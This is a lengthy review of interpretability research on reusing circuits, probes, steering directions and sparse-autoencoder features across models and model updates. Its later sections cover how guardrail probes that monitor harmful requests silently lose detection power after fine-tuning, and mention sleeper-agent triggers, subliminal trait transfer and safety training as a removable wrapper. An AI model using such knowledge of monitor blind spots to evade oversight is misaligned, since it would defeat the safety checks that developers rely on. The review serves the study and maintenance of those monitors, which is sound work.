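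Noise also increases the GPU time that mapping requires. Someone who maps a model before and after an update needs several maps of each version, or they may mistake noise for a change in the model. Makou and colleagues' extraction took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours per circuit, for one simple task in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG is faster, but its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

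Makou and colleagues raised accuracy by about five percentage points by keeping only the edges that appeared in most of their repetitions. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to the researcher's choice of settings, sorting edges into core, contingent and noise by how many configurations select them. So far it has been tried only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit will stay the same if the set of examples changes within certain limits.

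These remedies work best when the maps vary around a common answer. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task, so the choice of prompts probably explains little of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP. More prompts would make each method's map more stable but would not make the two maps agree. Anyone responsible for a deployed model would still have to test which map better predicts the effects of intervening on that model.

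## Directions and sparse-autoencoder features across models

Many findings about language models concern directions in activation space rather than heads or neurons. The weights of a linear probe, for example, form a direction, with one weight for each coordinate of the activations. Researchers also steer models by adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, for instance to make the output more positive. The axes that define a direction's coordinates differ arbitrarily between training runs, but a single calculation may be enough to translate every direction from one model to another.

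### The same direction in other coordinates

Suppose model A has only two coordinates. The first is positive for plural nouns and the second is positive for animals. Model B, trained from another seed, represents the same two properties but rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| cups | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| dog | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
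| cup | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

A probe trained on A has the weights (1, 0) and classifies a word as plural when the weighted sum is positive. It classifies all four words correctly in A. In B, the same weights separate things from animals, so the probe labels "cup" plural and "dogs" singular and gets two of the four words right, no better than chance. But B represents number as clearly as A does, and a probe with the weights (0, 1) classifies every word in B correctly.

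In models with more coordinates, a probe applied from another model without translation usually responds very weakly to any given feature, because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, that is 0.04.

Researchers can find the rotation as neuroscientists do in hyperalignment, from the two models' activations on the same inputs. With A's activations in a table X and B's in a table Y, one row per input, they subtract each column's average and look for the rotation or reflection R that solves

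minimise ‖XR − Y‖²

This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. A rotation doesn't change the length of XR, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the overlap between XR and Y. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives R = UVᵀ

The decomposition splits XᵀY into a rotation U, a stretch Σ and another rotation Vᵀ. Procrustes keeps the rotations and drops the stretch. In the example, XᵀY has the rows (0, 16) and (−4, 0), with stretches of 16 and 4. Dropping these leaves an R with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying A's probe (1, 0) by R gives (0, 1), the correct probe for B, with no need to label any words for B.

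The result depends on which shared inputs are used. "Dogs" and "cup" lie on one line through the origin, so with only those two words, a reflection would fit as well as the rotation. An animal probe transferred with that reflection would get "dog" and "cups" wrong.

In this example, B is an exact rotation of A, but nothing guarantees that training from another seed produces anything like a rotated copy.

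### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models develop roughly similar representations even when their architectures and training data differ. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), their Platonic representation hypothesis is that models' representations become more alike as the models get better at their tasks, perhaps because all of them are approaching the same picture of the world. Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different models place the same inputs close to each other, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

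Later studies found that such scores need a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's size can inflate its similarity to other models. For example, if researchers report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, deeper models score higher by chance because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle one model's inputs, so that "dog" in one model is compared with "cup" in the other, and count only the similarity beyond what the shuffled inputs produce.

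*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, larger models still agreed more on which inputs are neighbours. But the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, including centred kernel alignment and the Procrustes distance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies of the hypothesis reach different conclusions because they use different criteria for similarity.

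Untrained models are another useful baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), Usama and Chang report an average kernel alignment of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that training makes models less alike. At the least, the architecture and input text alone can produce a high score.

Two models can therefore score high on similarity without sharing anything a researcher could use. A more direct test is to transfer a direction from one model to another and check whether it still works.

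### Rotating one model's words into another

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran this test on language models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then applied it to the directions of 300 other words. The idea comes from earlier work on translating between human languages by rotating word vectors.

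Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared each rotated direction with the receiving model's own direction by their side effects on 2,499 other words. The rank correlation between the two sets of side effects, averaged over 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, was 0.78 halfway through the layers and 0.72 in the late layers. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave a correlation of zero or less.

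This is good evidence that models largely share the geometry of word directions, even across families and not just across seeds. Murphy and Brostow suggest why a rotation aligns the models so well. Each layer normalises the residual stream, dividing the vector by its length. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, but stretching one axis changes some vectors' lengths more than others', and the next layer's weights can't undo that. What each model computes therefore fixes its angles. They point out that this doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Their answer, that both have learned the same relations among concepts, is a conjecture.

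The agreement is much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. A word's direction from a language model, rotated into a classifier, favoured the right class but had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Rotating a classifier's direction into a language model produced 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction.

### What the map has to cover

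The success with word directions may not extend to probes for truthfulness or sentiment, which don't correspond to single words. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such tools on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted their maps by ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large weights.

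One tool was a direction that scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question, built from 50 labelled questions. They measured success as

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (target's own − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's ordinary accuracy. In Gemma-2-9B, the model's own direction raised accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 64% to 85%. A carried direction that reached 80% would have a recovery of 16/21, or 76%. The other main tool for reading activations was a probe that separates positive from negative reviews. The table shows how both fared with different maps.

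| Data used to fit the map | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction, carried by the first map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

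The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means the transferred direction did worse than the model's ordinary method of answering. Directions that steer a model towards refusing requests followed the same pattern. With ordinary questions, the transferred directions had about half the effect of the target's own, and they had the full effect once the map had been fitted on similar prompts.

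The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the first map recovered hardly any of the gain on ARC. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the direction reads a question followed by a candidate answer, whereas the map had seen only questions. They define a coverage score, c, which is roughly the share of a direction's length that lies along directions in which the fitting data vary. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the data vary only along the first axis. The map knows nothing about the second axis, so it carries over only the first component, and c is 0.6. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the right one satisfies

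sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the two models and the direction. With κ = 1, a coverage of 0.6 allows an error of up to 53 degrees, which is exactly the error in the example. A coverage of 0.95 allows 18 degrees.

Across more than 16,000 runs, this score's correlation with recovery ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the tool. It probably also explains some earlier failures. In the same 11 models, maps fitted on one subject predicted activations on that subject fairly well, but on other subjects they did worse than predicting the average.

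### Reading a property and changing it

A rotation carries probes and steering directions in the same way, but other linear maps don't. Suppose an activation (x, y) in model A corresponds to (4x, y) in model B. A step of (1, 1) in A becomes a step of (4, 1) in B. A probe that calculates x + y in A needs the weights (0.25, 1) in B, because B's first coordinate is four times as large. The two directions were identical in A but are about 62 degrees apart in B. With M for the map from A to B and N for the map back, the general rules are

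steering direction in B = M · (steering direction in A)

probe in B = Nᵀ · (probe in A)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. If the target's own probe scores 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, a carried probe that keeps 85% of the margin above chance scores 0.90.

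Steering directions carried over to the target model kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probe kept. Sadeghi and Becker treat this as a tendency because nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance. The maps also predicted activations less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones. According to Armstrong and colleagues, adding texts like these to the data used to fit the maps might have recovered much of the lost steering effect.

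Earlier results on steering are mixed. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B that change the language of a model's reply. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) report that directions from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version.

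Some transferred directions appear to work but do little better than a control. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which a direction taken from another model changed the target model's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Agarwal in which translated directions had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage was not statistically significant. Because the baseline was so high, the 71.0% is little evidence that the translation worked.

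### Dictionaries that depend on their own seed

Probes and steering directions answer a question the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for directions without being told what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it fires (f), and a decoder vector (d), which it adds to the sum. Ideally, one feature would fire on legal citations and another on percentages. If models shared features, researchers could describe each feature once and look for it in every new model. Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries from different language models and, according to Armstrong and colleagues, found that features recur across them.

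The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

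Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise.

Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common. An older autoencoder design, which penalises the total activity of the features, produced more overlap than the newer one, which keeps a fixed number active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older design, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

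All of this variation comes from the method, because the model was the same throughout. If autoencoders trained on two different Llama models shared 30% of their features, that overlap might therefore be no lower than the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Comparing features across models therefore requires the same control as comparing circuits.

Counting matched features may also understate the agreement, as it can with neurons. Suppose one autoencoder represents a three-dimensional part of the activations with the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No feature in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as shared, although both sets span the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in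 a large study. Features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information for reconstructing the activations and predicting the model's output. The others had little effect individually, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that did recur.

### Features up to a random rotation

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, makes the bolder claim that models trained from different seeds have the same features, up to a random rotation. It presents results from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Neither has been peer reviewed, and the models are small: a 104,000-parameter network that checks whether brackets match, and nine seeds of Pythia-70M.

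McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed's residual stream and applied it to another's, scoring the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. In Pythia, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in most of them. After a Procrustes rotation to align the two seeds' activations, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

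The first result clearly shows that raw coordinates don't carry over between seeds. The high scores after rotation are less informative than they look. In the small network, random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations of another seed, which scored 0.976 to 0.990. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when they contain none of the features it learned. The randomness of the rotations is also uninformative, since a rotation fitted between two unrelated sets of activations would look random too.

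A better test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers part of the correspondence, but the models are far from rotated copies of each other.

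Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, decoder vectors from different Pythia seeds matched with an average cosine above 0.9 in most layers. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated vector's best match should have a cosine of only about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and many features stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind initialised from a single seed. Retraining McCann's autoencoders from different seeds would show whether this explanation is correct.

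The post also recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in a model trained from another seed. It predicts that this will improve steering but reports no result.

### What a fitted map saves

Transferring a direction between models can save a lot of labelling. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the transferred ARC direction was as useful as about 25 labelled questions in the target model. A sentiment probe transferred using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews.

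Carrying a direction over from another model loses its advantage when labels are plentiful or hardly needed. With 200 labelled ARC questions, a direction built in the target model had a recovery of 109%, compared with 88% for the carried-over direction. A refusal direction needs only two sets of prompts, so building it in the target took no more labelling than carrying it over, and it worked about as well.

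Fitting a map also requires activations from the new model, which companies usually don't provide if they offer the model only through an online service. Researchers then have to choose a layer. A layer halfway through was suitable for steering towards refusal in most of the models Armstrong and colleagues tested. In Qwen2.5-72B, however, even the model's own direction had no effect there at any strength, and they had to use a layer three-quarters of the way through.

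The map also has to pass a test on inputs not used to fit it. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so a close fit to a few thousand inputs is weak evidence that it will work on others. Useful comparisons include a map fitted on mismatched inputs and a random direction transferred through the real map. For a steering direction, the test has to include an intervention, because a transferred probe can predict a property accurately even when the transferred steering direction has a much weaker effect than the target model's own direction.

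Researchers can use the coverage score to identify a map that is likely to fail without any labels from the new model, but they still need some labelled cases from that model to measure the accuracy of the carried-over tool. They need this test even when average results are good, because individual runs can do much worse. When Armstrong and colleagues added only 32 prompts to the map for refusal, recovery averaged 102% over 500 runs but was 44% in the worst run.

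## Fine-tuned and updated versions of one model

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, confirmed that, before any training, their copies reproduced the original's activations bit for bit at all 17 layers tested. The directions and head numbers in a map of the parent therefore keep their meaning in the fine-tuned model, with no need to fit a rotation between the two. The map can become less accurate only to the extent that training changes the model.

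Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far a direction rotated between four base models and two descendants of each. One descendant was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. In each model, Tsatsos took the direction from the average activation for safe requests to the average for unsafe ones. In the descendants, it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from the base model's direction.

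A rotation of that size does a probe little harm. Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe request gets a higher score than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 has d = 1.81. In the simplest case, where each class forms a round cloud, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of that distance. At 30 degrees, d falls to 1.57 and the AUC to 0.87. An untranslated probe in a model trained from another seed would typically be off by about 89 degrees, which would leave an AUC of 0.51.

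### Traits passed through number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found independent evidence that a shared starting point matters, in an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. Students picked up the teacher's trait mainly when both had started from the same model.

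A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is w₁ + w₂ and its liking for cats is w₁. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (1, 0), so its number answer becomes 1. The student trains only on that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training moves the student to (0.5, 0.5), and its liking for cats rises from 0 to 0.5. A student that starts at (0, 3) gives the answer 3. Training it towards 1 moves it to (−1, 2), and its liking for cats falls from 0 to −1.

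In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. In one case, a Qwen model fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

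Nief and colleagues varied the size of the addition and the prompts but not the starting weights, so their results don't contradict the role of shared starting weights. The results show, however, that sharing them isn't enough to produce the effect. Nief and colleagues could not test the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

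Tsatsos cites work with probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The same probe direction detected the trigger in sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models.

### One circuit in four versions of Llama

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, took a circuit from one model and tested the same heads in another, which is possible only when one model descends from the other. The task was to read where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, in Llama-7B and in three models fine-tuned from it.

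| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 0.01, so the circuit found in the parent also works in all three descendants. In the two arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B. Training had therefore improved an existing circuit, and copying activations from these models into Llama-7B also raised its accuracy. The heads kept their roles of finding the right box's position in the text and passing it on.

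The original circuit was incomplete for the arithmetic models, however. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits again in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The Jaccard overlap between the old and new circuits is therefore at most 72/175, or 0.41. The original heads still account for almost nine-tenths of the performance, so the overlap alone would make the change seem larger than it is.

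In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small models whose abilities they knew in advance. In one case, they built a transformer to count one letter, say "a", and fine-tuned it to count "b". If every fine-tuning text has exactly three more b's than a's, the model can get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding three. Fine-tuning typically produced this kind of small addition, which the researchers call a wrapper, and left the old ability in place. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, often restored the old behaviour.

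These models are far simpler than Llama-7B, and Jain and colleagues chose the tasks so that the old ability would be useful for the new one. Still, the result shows how a map can stay accurate while the model's behaviour changes. The circuit for counting a's is still in place, but a map of it would not show the added three. The researchers warn that safety training may be such a wrapper, which someone could accidentally remove by fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

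### Dictionaries moved from base to chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the chat version. They replaced a middle layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the error in predicting text:

share recovered = (error with the layer set to zero − error with the reconstruction) / (error with the layer set to zero − normal error)

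The chat version of Mistral-7B had an error of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer set to zero. With the base model's autoencoder, the error was 1.80, so that autoencoder recovered 98.8% of the difference (8.57/8.67). The chat model's own autoencoder recovered 99.0%.

This measure is lenient because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unrealistic. The base model's autoencoder explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, while the chat model's own autoencoder explained 69.2%. Tsatsos describes a later study by Galichin and colleagues that covered Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. In that study, base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and features from the base model remained relevant but fired in different patterns.

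There were two exceptions. The autoencoders failed on unusually large activations, such as those at the token that marks the beginning of a text. The researchers excluded these activations, less than 1% of the total, from the figures above. Transfer also failed altogether for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. For Mistral-7B, after 5 million tokens of extra training, the base autoencoder worked about as well on the chat model as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The extra training also fixed the problem with large activations.

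A dictionary that transfers this well can also measure what training changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) both describe keeping the original autoencoder fixed and running it on successive checkpoints. This avoids matching features between two separately trained dictionaries, which differ even for the same model. But a feature may fire less either because the model uses the concept less or because the concept's direction has moved. For example, a feature of strength 2 whose direction rotates by 30 degrees reads as 1.73, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before.

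A fixed dictionary also has no entry for anything that fine-tuning adds. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models together, so they can pick up concepts that emerge during fine-tuning.

### Probes after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the most extensive test of old probes on new model versions. Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and applied them to updated copies of the same models. Some copies were fine-tuned with LoRA. Others were quantised, which means each weight was stored with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run.

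Quantisation did little harm to the probes. Their AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 cases and never ended below 0.70. LoRA fine-tuning caused drops of at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had been quantised first. About one probe in seven ended below 0.70 after fine-tuning. The damage depended heavily on what the probe was trained to detect. This table covers all the updates together.

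| Probe for | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The updated models still encoded the information, but the old probes were reading it along the wrong direction.

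Tsatsos got a much more reassuring result, although the training was probably much heavier. On the DeepSeek and chat descendants, the AUC of base-model probes for unsafe requests changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on requests from other sources. On the DeepSeek models, the probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation alone would predict. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to what the probe reads.

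The two studies' results are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Duan used the same set for the last row of the table, the most stable of the four. Tsatsos also chose the layers where unsafe requests were easiest to separate from safe ones, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, including some where separation was poor. A claim about whether probes survive fine-tuning therefore needs to specify the property and the layer.

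The amount of further training alone is a poor predictor of whether a probe will still work. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models performed close to chance after 1,500 more training steps. By contrast, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe for OLMo3-7B's success on benchmarks, trained at the 200k checkpoint, had an AUC of 0.764 there and 0.763 at the 800k checkpoint. The models, learning rates and probed properties all differ, so these results don't establish a number of steps after which a probe stops working.

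The kind of training seems to matter more. Tsatsos excluded models that had gone through reinforcement learning alone because their activations were almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that followed probes through three stages of chat training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. The probes degraded most during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and much less during the later preference and reinforcement-learning stages.

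### A threshold that no longer fits

AUC measures only how often harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. A probe in use also needs a threshold, and an update can make that threshold unsuitable without changing how the requests rank. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays at 0.98, but the same threshold flags only 37% of harmful requests.

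Shire and Kim found almost exactly this when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to version 0.2. The probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The update also changed how the model handles token positions, so further training may not be the only cause. The worst case for false alarms was the change from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version, where the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1% to 15%, again with hardly any change in AUC.

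They made 18 such comparisons. The first nine were mostly between a base model and its chat version, and the share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine were mostly between successive chat models or stages of chat training, and the share at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the requests differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference. When they applied Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, to all 18 comparisons, no probe counted as stale.

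The new model's answers would not reveal such a failure, because the probe only reads the model's activations and does not affect its answers. Dingeto reports a more extreme case, in which a model was trained to keep its activations close to a reconstruction of them from a written explanation. The model still predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes lost accuracy, so information had been lost and realignment could not have recovered it. That training objective is unusual, but the result shows that good performance on text does not guarantee that a probe still works.

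Conversely, a probe can still rank answers well after its predicted scores become inaccurate. In the OLMo3-7B study, adding random noise to the 800k checkpoint's weights lowered its benchmark score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's AUC stayed near 0.75, but its predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. Checking the ranking alone would have missed most of the damage.

### Reusing a map and checking it

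Developers already rely on such tools. According to Shire and Kim, Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The statement leaves unclear whether Google retrains the probes for each release. Shire and Kim assume in their study that a probe is left in place through an update, and they make no claim about any deployed system. A system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, leaves the same uncertainty unless it names the checkpoint used for each internal analysis. How well an analysis of an earlier checkpoint applies to the released model depends on the training in between.

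The main reason to reuse interpretability results from an earlier version of a model is that redoing them takes a lot of work and computation. Retraining a probe means collecting labelled requests and running them through the new model. Training a new autoencoder for Mistral-7B took 160 times as many tokens as adapting the old one, and accurate circuit searches are slow even in small models. A developer with dozens of probes and frequent updates can't redo all of this every time, and for most small updates it would find nothing new. The reason to test again is that failures are common enough to matter and go unnoticed without testing. A safety team that kept using its old probe after the Mistral update would have missed nearly two-thirds of harmful requests while believing that it caught three-quarters.

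A reasonable compromise is to spot-check the original model's interpretability findings on the new version and repeat the full analysis only if they fail the check.

Checking a probe means scoring a stored set of labelled examples again and counting errors at the threshold in use. The set must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. With 1,000 harmless requests and a threshold meant to flag 1% of them, about 10 flags are normal, give or take 3, so 20 would be a clear warning. With 100 requests, one flag is normal and two would not be evidence of a change. Shire and Kim also tried a check that needs only stored harmless requests and uses the average and spread of their scores to estimate the new rate at which the probe flags them. In their first group of updates, across all the layers tested, this check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly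 flagged no change in 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC detected 2%. They recommend no substitute for labelled harmful requests when measuring how many of those the probe catches.

To check a circuit in the new version, researchers ablate it. They switch off the mapped heads, switch off the same number of random heads for comparison, and see whether the damage matches what they found in the parent. They should also run the mapped heads alone, as Prakash and colleagues did. In Goat-7B, switching heads off would probably have shown only that the old ones still matter. Running them alone gave 0.73 instead of 0.82, which indicated that other heads now contributed too. A gap of that size hardly matters for understanding how the model tracks objects, but someone who wants to disable the ability completely would need a new map.

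Neither check can find a mechanism that fine-tuning has added for some other purpose, since both start from the old map. Another study that Shire and Kim cite also found that a compressed model can stop refusing harmful requests while a probe still detects them well. The spot check therefore has to be combined with ordinary tests of behaviour.

When a check fails, researchers can try repairs that take less work than mapping the model again. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless requests returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine of Shire and Kim's first comparisons. If the probe's ranking has become less accurate, researchers can fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones without labels. In Duan's experiments, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by a standard based on AUC. But in every case where Shire and Kim fitted such a map by ridge regression,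 the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5. A realigned probe therefore needs a new threshold and another check before it is used again.
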